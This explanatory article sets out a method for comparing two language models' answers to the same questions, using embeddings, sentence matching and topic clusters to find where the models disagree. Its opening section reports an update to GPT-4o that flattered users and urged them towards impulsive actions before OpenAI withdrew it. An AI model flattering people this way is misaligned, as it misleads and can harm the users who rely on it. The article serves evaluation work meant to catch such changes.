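# Comparing two language models' answers to the same questions: finding where they differ and whether they disagree

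## What is being compared, and what counts as disagreement

Comparing two language models' answers to the same questions lets an investigator find out how the models differ without deciding beforehand where to look. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text; ChatGPT runs on one. The two models may be an old and a new version of one product, or the products of rival companies. The investigator puts a large set of questions to both models, has a computer turn every answer into a list of numbers, and looks for the topics on which the two models' lists differ most. The result is a list of topics worth reading. Answers can differ for reasons other than disagreement, so it takes a further step to find out whether the models disagree on those topics, meaning that at least one of them must be wrong.

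### Why fixed tests are not enough

Most testing of language models relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Each benchmark measures one thing, such as arithmetic or willingness to help with a crime. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that evaluators therefore find only what the tests were designed to find.

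This weakness affected ChatGPT users in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from the company's behaviour tests had generally looked good before launch, as had those from a small user trial. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI launched the update even though a few expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off.

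OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later traced the habit to a training reward that favoured metaphors with creatures in them. OpenAI noticed the habit after users complained about an overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to count it. Benchmark scores didn't reveal the problem, and nobody would have thought to write a test for that word in advance.

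Models from different companies can differ in even more ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared a Llama model from Meta with a Qwen model from Alibaba. They found an internal feature in Qwen that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. This required access to the models' internal workings, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems, but anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. Kempf and colleagues compared only answers and still found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, table use was 0.7% in the stable version and 13.9% in a preview.

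The answers have to be whole texts. Many tests reduce an answer to a single word. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, because two models can both begin with "Yes" and then differ in how they hedge, justify or frame the reply.

### One question, many answers

A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. It builds a text piece by piece, and the software draws each piece at random from a set of candidates, choosing likelier ones more often. This is called sampling, and researchers control it with two settings, temperature and top-p. Raising the temperature makes unlikely pieces more frequent. A top-p of 0.9 limits the draw to the likeliest candidates that together hold 90% of the probability.

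*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses 50 answers from each of 15 models to a single prompt, sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. Providers had retired two of the models by the time the researchers checked a second wording of the prompt, and such retirements can make a comparison hard to repeat. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 questions.

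A journalist's experiment shows why one answer per model is too few. For *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 dates in world history and gathered about 300 lists. A list from ChatGPT and a list from Google's Gemini had on average 14 events in common out of 100, and two lists from ChatGPT had only 18. Someone who compared just one list from each might wrongly attribute all 86 mismatches to the difference between the companies, although two ChatGPT lists already have 82.

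### Four answers about a coin

Suppose the question is whether a country should abolish its smallest coin, and that sampling has produced these four answers (all invented):

- The plain yes: "Yes, the country should abolish its smallest coin, because the coin costs more to make than it is worth."
- The plain no: "No, the country should keep its smallest coin, because the coin costs less to make than it is worth."
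- The chatty yes: "Picture the jar of coppers on your kitchen shelf. Nobody spends them! Three reasons to let them go: (1) the mint loses money on every one; (2) tills can round to the nearest five; (3) pockets get lighter."
- The refusal: "I would rather not take a side on whether the country should abolish its smallest coin. That is a decision for voters."

The plain yes and the plain no give opposite advice, but each has 19 words, and 16 of them are identical and in the same place. The chatty yes gives the same advice as the plain yes, for the same main reason, but the two share only the words "the" and "to". The refusal takes no position, but it has seven words in a row in common with the plain yes because it repeats the question. A program that compared only wording would pair the plain yes with the plain no and leave the chatty yes on its own.

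In real texts, too, shared wording can be a poor guide to whether two passages agree. de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, collected pairs of sentences that contradict each other. In one pair, capital punishment is "a catalyst for more crime" in one sentence and "a deterrent to crime" in the other. In another pair, nearly all the content words match, but Santer succeeded Delors as president of the European Commission in one sentence and Delors succeeded Santer in the other. Kayser-Bril gives two entries from the history lists that refer to the same event but have almost no words in common. One is about the first atomic bomb used in warfare, and the other is about the Enola Gay taking off for Hiroshima.

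### The kinds of difference

Set beside the plain yes, another answer can differ in several ways, and only incompatible claims amount to disagreement in the strict sense.

| Kind of difference | Another answer to the coin question | Can it be right together with the plain yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible claims | "The country should keep the coin." | No |
| Emphasis or omission | "Abolition would hurt charities that collect small change." | Yes |
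| Refusal | "That is a decision for voters." | Yes |
| Confidence | "The country should probably abolish it, but the case is close." | Yes |
| Form | The chatty yes | Yes |

*Disagreement without belief* (2021) lists three variants of the usual view among philosophers: two beliefs disagree when one is the negation of the other, when their contents are inconsistent, or when they cannot both be true. The coin answers show how these differ. "Costs more than it is worth" is not the negation of "costs less than it is worth", since the cost might equal the value, but the two are inconsistent. "The coin is pure copper" is logically consistent with "a magnet picks up the coin", but they cannot both be true, because magnets do not attract copper. The third variant, the widest, is the useful one for comparing models, because anyone who receives two such answers has been given at least one false statement,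 whatever their logical form.

The coin question is about what to do, which seems different from a question about what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) restates a dispute over an action as a dispute over the claim "We should do X". The plain yes and the plain no therefore disagree about two things, whether the country should abolish the coin and what the coin costs. A reader could use the mint's accounts to settle the dispute about cost without settling whether the country should abolish the coin.

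De Marneffe and colleagues loosened the logician's standard to get a definition that a computer program could work with. They count two sentences as contradictory if the two are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" count, although each might have sold the other a boat. They also require both texts to concern the same event. In the coin example, an answer about the American cent and an answer about the British penny can give opposite advice and both be right, so an investigator whose question doesn't name the country will record false conflicts.

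Their rule for reported opinions is harder to accept for this purpose. They mark two texts as contradictory when the views they report clash, even if both reports are accurate. By that rule, an answer that gives the economists' case for abolition contradicts one that gives the charities' case against it. A user may well want to know that one model brings up the economists and the other the charities, but the answers differ in emphasis and could both be right.

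An omission can still matter more than a contradiction. In Kayser-Bril's 70,000 events, the fall of Rome in 476 appeared hundreds of times and the fall of Angkor in 1431 never appeared. A list that omits Angkor doesn't contradict one that includes it, but a student who learned history from the shorter list wouldn't learn that Angkor fell.

Whether a refusal counts as disagreement is disputed. On the encyclopedia's most straightforward definition, someone who believes a claim disagrees with someone who suspends judgment on it, so the refusal would disagree with both yeses. But a refusal need not express any judgment, or even the suspension of one. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that they could turn up or down to make the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text or reproduce it. The feature seems to control the output rather than express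 a view about the text. A refusal by one model is therefore worth reporting as a separate category.

If two people both accept a claim but one is more confident in it, they disagree in what the encyclopedia calls a slightly artificial sense, but not in the strict sense.

Form is everything about how an answer expresses its content. Qiu and colleagues measured 25 properties of answers, most of them formal: length, paragraphs, headings, lists, bold type, punctuation, emotional tone, and stock phrases at the start and end. They concluded from 18 models that models say similar things in different words. The models differed most in their opening and closing phrases and their use of headings. If that holds generally, an investigator who finds a large difference between two models should suspect a difference in form before a difference in position.

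### Turning answers into numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts on related matters get nearby lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an embedding with only two can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, depends on the angle between two arrows. The formula, given by Singh (2024) in *Natural Language Processing*, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each arrow.

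cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂) / (|v| × |w|), where |v| = √(v₁² + v₂²)

In a made-up example, the plain yes gets (4, 3), the plain no (3, 4) and the chatty yes (5, 0). All three arrows have length 5, so each sum is divided by 5×5 = 25. For the plain yes and the plain no, the sum is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For the two yeses, the sum is 4×5 + 3×0 = 20, and the similarity is 20/25 = 0.80. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, so the opposite answers are 0.04 apart and the answers that agree are 0.20 apart, five times as far. Doubling the plain yes to (8, 6) would leave its similarities unchanged, because the division removes the effect of length. A similarity of 1 means that two arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at a right angle. The formula doesn't take truth or advice into account, and Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding similarity of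 whole answers tracks human judgments of meaning only moderately.

A distance measure lets the investigator account for the variation that sampling causes in each model's answers. The within-model distance is the average distance between one model's repeated answers to the same question. The between-model distance is the average distance between one model's answers and the other's. Qiu and colleagues measured 0.101 within and 0.176 between, averaged over their models and questions, so the within-model distance was more than half the between-model distance. The excess distance is the between-model distance minus the average of the two within-model distances, here 0.075.

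Investigators can also use embeddings to group the questions. A clustering program puts texts with nearby embeddings in the same group. The common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Pope and colleagues sorted the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, into 15 groups in this way. The coin question would probably be grouped with others about cash, prices and the mint. If two models differ on the coin question and on most of the others in its group, the wording of one question is a poor explanation for the difference.

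### The order of work

The investigator collects a broad set of questions, sets some aside as held-out questions, and sorts the rest into clusters by topic. Both models answer every question several times under the same settings. The program embeds the answers and calculates, for each cluster, how much further apart the two models' answers are than repeated answers from the same model. Clusters where this gap is unusually large are flagged. For each flagged cluster, the investigator repeats the procedure on matched clusters, which are groups of questions of similar length, type and format on other topics, to check whether the gap is related to the topic. A person or a language model must then read the answers and decide whether they contain incompatible claims or only differ in emphasis, confidence, form or willingness to answer. The investigator tests any difference found this way on the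 held-out questions, which were not used to find it.

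## What embedding similarity registers and what it misses

If two opposite answers get nearby embeddings, the program won't flag their topic, so probably nobody will read them. How often this happens depends on the embedding model and on what its developers trained it to do.

### Training for search

Developers build many embedding models for search. A search program embeds the user's question and returns the stored texts with the nearest embeddings. According to Qiu and colleagues, general-purpose embedding models are trained mostly on matching and retrieval tasks like this, which emphasise shared topics and themes.

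The usual method is contrastive training. The developers collect a very large number of pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The training program takes one question, the passage that belongs to it and some passages that belong to other questions. It calculates the cosine similarity between the question and each passage, and then adjusts the model to increase the right passage's share of the total:

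share = e^(10 × cos(question, right passage)) / sum of e^(10 × cos(question, passage)) over all the passages

The developers choose the constant, here 10. A larger constant makes small differences in similarity count for more.

Suppose the question is the one about the coin. The right passage is the plain yes, with a similarity of 0.80, and the wrong passages are a soup recipe and a guide to bicycle repair, each with a similarity of 0.30. The share of the plain yes is then 99%, so the program has almost nothing to correct. If the plain no were added as a wrong passage, with a similarity of 0.78, the share of the plain yes would fall to 55%, and the program would push the plain no away from the question. But the program usually draws the wrong passages from other questions, so they seldom include the opposite answer to the same question. If the developers did collect the plain no, they probably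 labeled it as another right passage, since someone searching for the coin question may want to read both sides.

Training for search then pulls both answers' embeddings towards the question's, which limits how far apart they can be. If each answer has a similarity of 0.90 with the question, its embedding is about 26 degrees from the question's. The two answers can then be at most 52 degrees apart, so their similarity to each other is at least 0.62. In general, if both have similarity c with the question, the minimum is 2c² − 1 (about 0.81 for c = 0.95). The two answers could still lie on opposite sides of the question, so their embeddings may partly reflect the positions they take. But this training does little to preserve that difference unless the developers deliberately include contradicting texts as wrong passages.

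### What readers count as similar

Qiu and colleagues tested embedding similarity against human judgment. They took 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended questions people had asked AI systems. The two answers in each pair responded to the same question, and the pairs covered the range of embedding similarity except for the extreme 5% at each end. They also edited some answers to vary headings, bullet points and stock phrases without changing the content.

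Eight people rated the pairs, with three ratings for each pair. In the first round they gave each pair one mark for overall similarity, from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). A day later they marked the same pairs twice more, once for meaning and once for form. Meaning covered the main points, recommendations and information, and form covered layout, sentence construction and tone. The raters received the instructions for the second round only after finishing the first, so the distinction between meaning and form could not have influenced their overall marks.

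Overall similarity marks in the study depended mostly on meaning. Their rank correlation with meaning was 0.714 when form was held constant, and their rank correlation with form was 0.326 when meaning was held constant. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

The researchers then compared the marks for meaning with several automatic measures:

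| Measure | Correlation with rated meaning |
|---|---|
| Sentence-by-sentence matching of embeddings | 0.606 |
| BLEU (shared runs of up to four words) | 0.538 |
| ROUGE-L (longest sequence of words in common) | 0.525 |
| Embedding similarity of the whole answers | 0.417 |

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 17% for whole-answer embeddings and about 37% for sentence matching. Even the two measures based only on shared words matched the raters' judgments more closely than the whole-answer embedding did. This is surprising because shared words paired the two opposite answers in the coin example. The reason is probably that pairs like that plain yes and plain no are rare in Infinity-Chat, where many questions ask for a joke, a title or a list of ideas. When two answers to such a question make the same points,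 they often use the same words.

The gap between 0.417 for whole-answer embeddings and 0.606 for sentence matching may come partly from how the text was prepared. The whole-answer embeddings used the raw text, including the marks for headings and bold type. Before matching sentences, the researchers removed those marks, along with tables and code blocks. Qiu and colleagues call the sentence-matching figure only "numerically higher", which is suitably cautious for 90 pairs.

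The human marks are also an imperfect standard. When two people rated the same pairs for meaning, their marks had a correlation of only 0.445. Each rater was consistent, so the disagreement wasn't due to carelessness. In 24 cases a rater saw a pair again with the answers in reverse order, and the mark for meaning stayed the same in 19 of them and never changed by more than one point. People apparently have different ideas of what it takes for two answers to mean the same thing. Averaging three marks per pair evens out some of these differences, so an automatic measure can correlate better with the average than one rater does with another.

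Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with rated form (0.140). The raters' marks for form depended heavily on whether both answers used lists (0.590), how long they were (0.412) and whether they had headings (0.389). Across all 500 pairs, the correlations of these features with embedding similarity were 0.139, 0.075 and −0.020. Two other embedding models gave similar results.

The weak correlation between form and embedding similarity mostly helps when comparing what two models claim, because models differ a great deal in form. But that correlation is across single pairs of answers, and form can still affect a comparison of models. If one model uses lists in nearly every answer and the other never does, even a small effect shifts similarity in the same direction on every question, and averaging over hundreds of questions won't remove it. Grammar is more strongly linked to embedding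 similarity than layout is. Similarity in the mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes in two answers had a correlation of about 0.53 with embedding similarity.

Form can mislead human readers too. Qiu and colleagues took three pairs of answers with low embedding similarity and edited them so that both answers had headings, bullet points, bold type and stock opening and closing phrases. All eight raters marked the edited pairs, which averaged lower than ordinary low-similarity pairs for meaning (2.08 against 2.62) but higher overall (2.42 against 2.13). Three pairs are very few, but they suggest that an investigator who reads answers side by side should be wary of matching layouts.

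### Answers that contradict each other

In one pair from the collection, the answers directly contradict each other. Both respond to a request for an example of a linear graph. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and the degree of a point is the number of lines that meet there. The first answer defines a linear graph as a row of points in which the two end points have degree 1. The second defines it as a graph in which every point has degree 2, which would make it a ring. But its example is a row of five points, A to E, in which A and E have degree 1.

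The embedding similarity of this pair is 0.852, which is a distance of 0.148. Qiu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.176 between answers by different models, so a program would treat this pair as slightly closer than usual. The three raters gave marks of 4, 3 and 2 for meaning, and all gave 1 for form. The two definitions cannot both be right, and a student who copied the second would get it wrong. The 4 is still understandable, because both answers describe a row of points, illustrate it and mention that it is also called a path.

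In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings could be used to check language models' answers to medical questions against reference answers. They used the embedding model GTE-large-en-v1.5 to embed a language model's answer, the reference answer and the negation of the reference answer. The reference answer and its negation had the second-highest similarity of all the pairs they compared. Only the language model's conclusion was closer to the reference answer. A program that accepted answers based on their similarity to the reference answer could therefore also accept the negation.

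Jiang and colleagues also used GTE-large-en-v1.5 in a medical test with three labels: one text follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right 23.4% of the time, worse than the 33.3% expected from random guessing. This is partly because cosine similarity is a single number, which is high both for a text that repeats a claim and for one that denies it, so treating high similarity as agreement gets the denials wrong. But the test was also difficult for other reasons. RoBERTa-large-mnli, a model trained to assign these three labels, scored only 27.0%. It was not designed for long texts, so the researchers had to cut them into pieces.

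These results come from one embedding model, and another may separate claims from their denials better. Before starting a comparison, an investigator can test an embedding model by taking, say, 50 of the collected answers and writing two versions of each, one that keeps the position in new words and one that reverses it in nearly the same words. If the reversed version is often closer to the original than the reworded one is, a small embedding distance is not evidence that two answers agree.

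Sentences that differ only by a negation are a severe test for embeddings, because real answers with opposite positions usually differ in more than one word. An answer in favor of keeping a coin may discuss charities and rising prices, while an answer in favor of abolishing it may discuss the mint's losses. An embedding can pick up those different subjects even if it barely distinguishes "abolish" from "keep".

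### A check on mathematical solutions

The best evidence that embedding distance reflects differences in substance comes from mathematics. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to solve problems without giving it the correct solutions. To keep the model from repeating the same solution, they rewarded solutions whose embeddings differed from those of its other attempts, so they needed to know whether a large distance meant a different mathematical approach or only different wording.

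One test used 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 64 solutions to each from one small model. For each problem, pairs of solutions were drawn from the most similar third and the least similar third, as measured by cosine similarity. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then decided whether the two solutions in each pair used the same approach. Its decisions matched the cosine ranking in 83.9% of pairs, where a match meant "same approach" for a high-similarity pair or "different approach" for a low-similarity pair. The embedding clearly captured something about the mathematics, since the match would have been 50% if cosine similarity were unrelated to the approach. Both groups would then have had the same proportion of same-approach pairs.

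The judge model found the same approach in 77.2% of the most similar pairs and different approaches in 90.6% of the least similar pairs. The overall figure is exactly halfway between these two, which implies that the groups were the same size. For every 100 pairs in each group, the results are:

| | Same approach | Different approach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most similar pairs | 77.2 | 22.8 |
| 100 least similar pairs | 9.4 | 90.6 |
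| Total | 86.6 | 113.4 |

More than a fifth of the most similar pairs used different approaches, and 20% of all pairs with different approaches (22.8 out of 113.4) were in the most similar group. The table therefore doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the embedding rarely rates two distinct solutions as similar. The 90.6% supports the reverse claim, that the embedding seldom puts two solutions with the same approach far apart. It did so for 11% of the same-approach pairs (9.4 out of 86.6). This result may matter more to Zhou and colleagues, because they didn't want to reward a model for restating an old solution.

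A large distance between two models' answers is therefore better evidence that the answers differ than a small distance is that they agree. A flagged cluster is worth reading, but an investigator shouldn't assume that the models agree on the unflagged ones.

The percentages depend on how the researchers chose the pairs. They left out the middle third, where mistakes are probably more common. They also selected the most similar third separately for each problem. If 80% of the pairs for some problem used different approaches, even a perfect embedding would have to put some of them in the most similar third. Some of the 22.8% may therefore be due to the cut-off. The judge model can also make mistakes.

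The check is also about approaches, and two solutions with different approaches can reach the same correct answer. In a smaller example, Zhou and colleagues embedded eight solutions to one problem. Six gave the answer 19 and formed a tight group, while the solutions that gave 31 and 7221 lay apart from it and from each other. Here distance coincided with incompatible answers, presumably because the reasoning also differed. The researchers assume that if a solution follows the correct path and fails only on a minor step, its embedding stays close to those of the correct solutions.

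All 64 solutions to a problem came from one model, so they were probably written in much the same style. To test how much wording matters, Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 300 solutions in different words while keeping every step. The average similarity between a rewritten solution and its original was 0.834, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. Subtracting each from 1 gives distances of 0.166 and 0.319, so rewording alone produced about half the distance found between separate solutions, though Zhou and colleagues describe its effect as marginal.

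Subtracting the within-model distances does not remove the effect of wording from a comparison of two models, because each model has habits of wording that persist across its answers. Two models could therefore have a noticeable excess distance on a topic even if they made exactly the same claims.

### What happens to long answers

An embedding model turns a 19-word answer and an essay of several thousand words into lists of numbers of the same length. The short answer, a plain yes, makes one main claim, but an essay may make 50, and a list of that same length has to represent them all.

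Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and the software may cut off whatever exceeds it, so an embedding can miss the end of a very long answer. The limits are in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which are often shorter than a word. Zhou and colleagues repeated their training with a different embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which accepts only about 8,000 tokens, while the solutions could be up to 12,288 tokens long. The trained system solved 39.7% of the problems from the 2024 AIME at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 43.2% with the original embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and 27.0% without any reward for different solutions. The researchers suggest that truncation explains the gap of 3.5 percentage points between the two embedding models, but differences in the models' training and design could also contribute.

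Most answers to everyday questions are far shorter than 8,000 tokens. Truncating longer answers is a serious problem when comparing positions, because many answers put the recommendation at the end. An investigator can count the answers that exceed the limit before embedding them.

Even when an answer fits within the embedding model's input limit, its decisive sentence can have little effect on the embedding. A common way to build an embedding is to calculate a list of numbers for each piece of the text and average the lists. In a simplified example, two answers have ten sentences each, and nine of them are identical, with the embedding (1, 0). The tenth sentence recommends abolishing a coin in one answer, with the embedding (0, 1), and keeping it in the other, with the embedding (0, −1). The averages are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, although the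 answers make opposite recommendations. A real model is likely to separate the two deciding sentences less than this example does, because their embeddings here point in exactly opposite directions.

The averages are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), and the distance between them is 0.024. If the answers contained only the recommendation, the distance would be 2, the largest possible value. With k identical sentences and one opposite sentence, the distance is 2/(k² + 1), so doubling the number of identical sentences cuts it to roughly a quarter. At 19 identical sentences, it is below 0.006. Embedding models that don't take a plain average won't follow this formula, but they also have to fit the whole answer into one list of numbers.

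Zhou and colleagues found the opposite trend in their check on mathematical solutions. The judge model agreed with the cosine ranking more often for long solutions than for short ones, although not at every step:

| Length of solutions in tokens | Problems | Most similar pairs with the same approach | Least similar pairs with different approaches | Overall match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
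| 3,000 to 4,500 | 20 | 80.0% | 91.7% | 85.8% |
| 4,500 to 6,000 | 13 | 69.2% | 89.7% | 79.5% |
| Over 6,000 | 15 | 88.9% | 95.6% | 92.2% |

They infer that longer solutions give the embedding more structure to work with. Each row contains different problems, so the kind of problem may matter as much as the length. Even if they are right, the result is compatible with the coin example. A mathematical approach affects most lines of a solution, so each extra line adds evidence of it, but a recommendation may take up only one sentence, and each extra sentence of shared background reduces its influence on the embedding. Greater length probably makes differences that run through a whole answer easier for an embedding to register, and differences in a single claim harder.

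### Matching sentence by sentence

The sentence-matching measure that did best against the human raters is called InfoMatch. Qiu and colleagues split both answers into sentences and embed each sentence separately. For every sentence in answer A, the program finds the most similar sentence in answer B, wherever it stands, and takes the average of these best similarities. It then does the same from B to A. If the two averages are P and R, the score is:

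InfoMatch = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose A has two sentences and B has three, with these invented similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The best matches for A1 and A2 are 0.9 and 0.8, so P = 0.85. The best matches for B1, B2 and B3 are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, so R = 0.67. The score is about 0.75. B3 lowers the score because nothing in A corresponds to it. An investigator can read B3 to see what A left out, which a single embedding of each answer would not reveal.

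Matching also reduces the problem of the other sentences outweighing one that differs. In the example where the answers share nine sentences and make opposite recommendations in the tenth, each recommendation's best match has a similarity of 0. The score is therefore 0.9 and the distance is 0.1, about four times the distance between the averaged embeddings. But the recommendation still counts for only a tenth of the score, and would count for a twentieth in an answer twice as long.

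None of this helps if the embedding model puts a sentence and its denial close together. The plain yes and the plain no have one sentence each, so matching them gives the same similarity as before, 0.96 with the invented embeddings. In longer answers, the method can hide a conflict. It pairs each sentence with the most similar one in the other answer, so "the coin costs more to make than it is worth" may well be paired with a sentence that says it costs less, and the program records a good match. Splitting an answer also removes sentences from their context. "That would be a mistake" can match the same words in another answer even if one refers to abolishing the coin and the other to keeping it. Qiu and colleagues also leave out tables and blocks of code, so the method misses any claim that appears only there.

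The choice between whole-answer embeddings and InfoMatch can reverse a conclusion. Qiu and colleagues compared models released in 2024 with models released in 2026 and found that the average distance between different models fell by 10.0% when measured with whole-answer embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured with InfoMatch.

The matched sentences can be more useful than the score. Sentences that match closely across two answers often address the same point, which is where a contradiction is most likely. An investigator can have the program list the closest pairs for a person or a judge model to check for incompatible claims. Sentences without a close match belong on a separate list, because they are more likely to reflect omissions or differences of emphasis.

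## Locating the topics on which two models differ

Most of the procedure for finding the topics on which two models differ is the same for whole-answer embeddings and sentence matching, but the mathematics is simpler for embeddings.

### Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

The choice of questions limits what a comparison can find. Questions about recipes and algebra won't reveal that two models give different advice about immigration. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice tests. The prompts cover many subjects, but most ask for a fact or a solution, and the median answer was only 74 tokens long. Questions from real users are better for eliciting advice and opinions.

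Even a broad, fixed set of prompts can miss rare behaviour. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* raises this objection and proposes a program that writes its own questions as it searches for differences and checks them. An investigator can use both methods, starting with a fixed set and then writing new questions on the topics where the models seem to differ.

Topic differences can also be found without asking the models questions. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 models by giving them only neutral openings such as "Actually,". OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts, while Meta's Llama models favoured literature. But the topics a model writes about when given no subject do not reliably predict how it answers questions on them. GPT-OSS wrote about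 law in less than 0.2% of its texts, although it does not necessarily do worse than the other models on tests of law.

Each model should answer each question at least twice, because measuring within-model distance requires two answers to the same question. Qiao and colleagues collected one answer per prompt and acknowledge that their distances include random variation from sampling. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) used ten answers per prompt. An investigator who can collect 10,000 answers per model could ask 2,000 questions five times each or 1,000 questions ten times each. According to *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024), the better choice depends on how the answers vary, and a complicated mixture of answers needs more repeats. For locating topics, more questions will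 probably help more than more repeats, since a cluster's score is an average over its questions.

Both models need the same temperature, top-p, length limit, language and accompanying instructions, because a difference in settings could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between the models. An investigator should also collect both models' answers within the same few days, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

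The program then embeds the questions and the answers. When Qiao and colleagues repeated their comparison with three other embedding models, the new rankings of model pairs correlated with the original at 0.92 to 0.93. This suggests that the choice of embedding model has little effect on rankings based on averages over 10,000 prompts. It could have more effect on a ranking of clusters, because a cluster may contain only 50 questions.

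### Grouping the questions

An average over all the questions can show that two models differ, but not on which topics. To find the topics, the investigator clusters the questions by their embeddings. Embeddings tend to emphasise topic over position, which is a weakness when comparing answers but useful for grouping questions. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) embedded 84 opinion-poll questions and had a language model tag each one by topic. Questions with the same tag had similar embeddings.

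In *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like language in models' answers, researchers embedded users' prompts, sorted them into 10 clusters with k-means, and read examples to name each cluster. They then compared the answers on each topic, including coding, life advice and politics.

K-means assigns every question to a cluster, even a question that fits none of them well. HDBSCAN groups questions whose embeddings are densely packed and leaves isolated questions out as outliers, without needing the number of clusters in advance. In *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), it produced 29 topics and a group of outliers. The outliers are also worth examining, since two models may differ most on unusual questions.

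A cluster's name should distinguish it from neighbouring clusters. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a language model receives examples from inside the cluster and from just outside it, and must write a name and description that fit only those inside. For example, a cluster about coins that lies next to one about bank loans could be named "cash and coins" instead of "money".

Clustering the answers instead would let the models' own habits affect the groups. Kwon and Zou had no questions to cluster, and when they mapped the models' texts, one group consisted mainly of multiple-choice exam questions written by Alibaba's Qwen models, so a habit of format appeared as a topic. The same could happen even when both models answer the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports that 617 of 750 answers to the request "Write a metaphor about time" gave exactly one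 metaphor, and most of the others offered several to choose from. The five OpenAI models never offered a choice. A program that clustered these answers might put those with several metaphors in a separate group, which would contain no OpenAI answers to compare them with.

Clustering the answers can also hide the difference an investigator is looking for. Suppose one model usually recommends abolishing a coin and the other usually recommends keeping it. If the program puts the two recommendations in separate groups, the answers within each group will be similar, so the distance between the models will be small in both. Clustering the questions avoids this because each group then contains equal numbers of answers from both models to the same questions, and the answers don't affect how the questions are grouped.

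### Excess distance

The program calculates the excess distance for each question. With five answers from each model, it averages over 25 pairs of answers by different models and 10 pairs within each model:

excess = between-model distance − (within-model distance of A + within-model distance of B) / 2

The cluster's score is the average excess over its questions. Here are two invented clusters:

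| | Between | Within A | Within B | Average within | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Cluster 2 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The investigator should read cluster 1 first, because its excess distance is more than five times that of cluster 2. In cluster 1, each model's answers are fairly similar to one another and consistently differ from the other model's. Cluster 2 has the larger raw between-model distance, but two answers by the same model are almost as far apart there as two answers by different models. It might consist of requests for story ideas, where any two answers differ.

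Real topics also vary in this way. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* gives the average similarity between repeated answers by the same model for 12 topics. The averages range from 0.741 to 0.854, which correspond to distances of 0.259 and 0.146. The raw distance between two identical models would therefore be 0.113 larger on the topic with the lowest similarity than on the topic with the highest.

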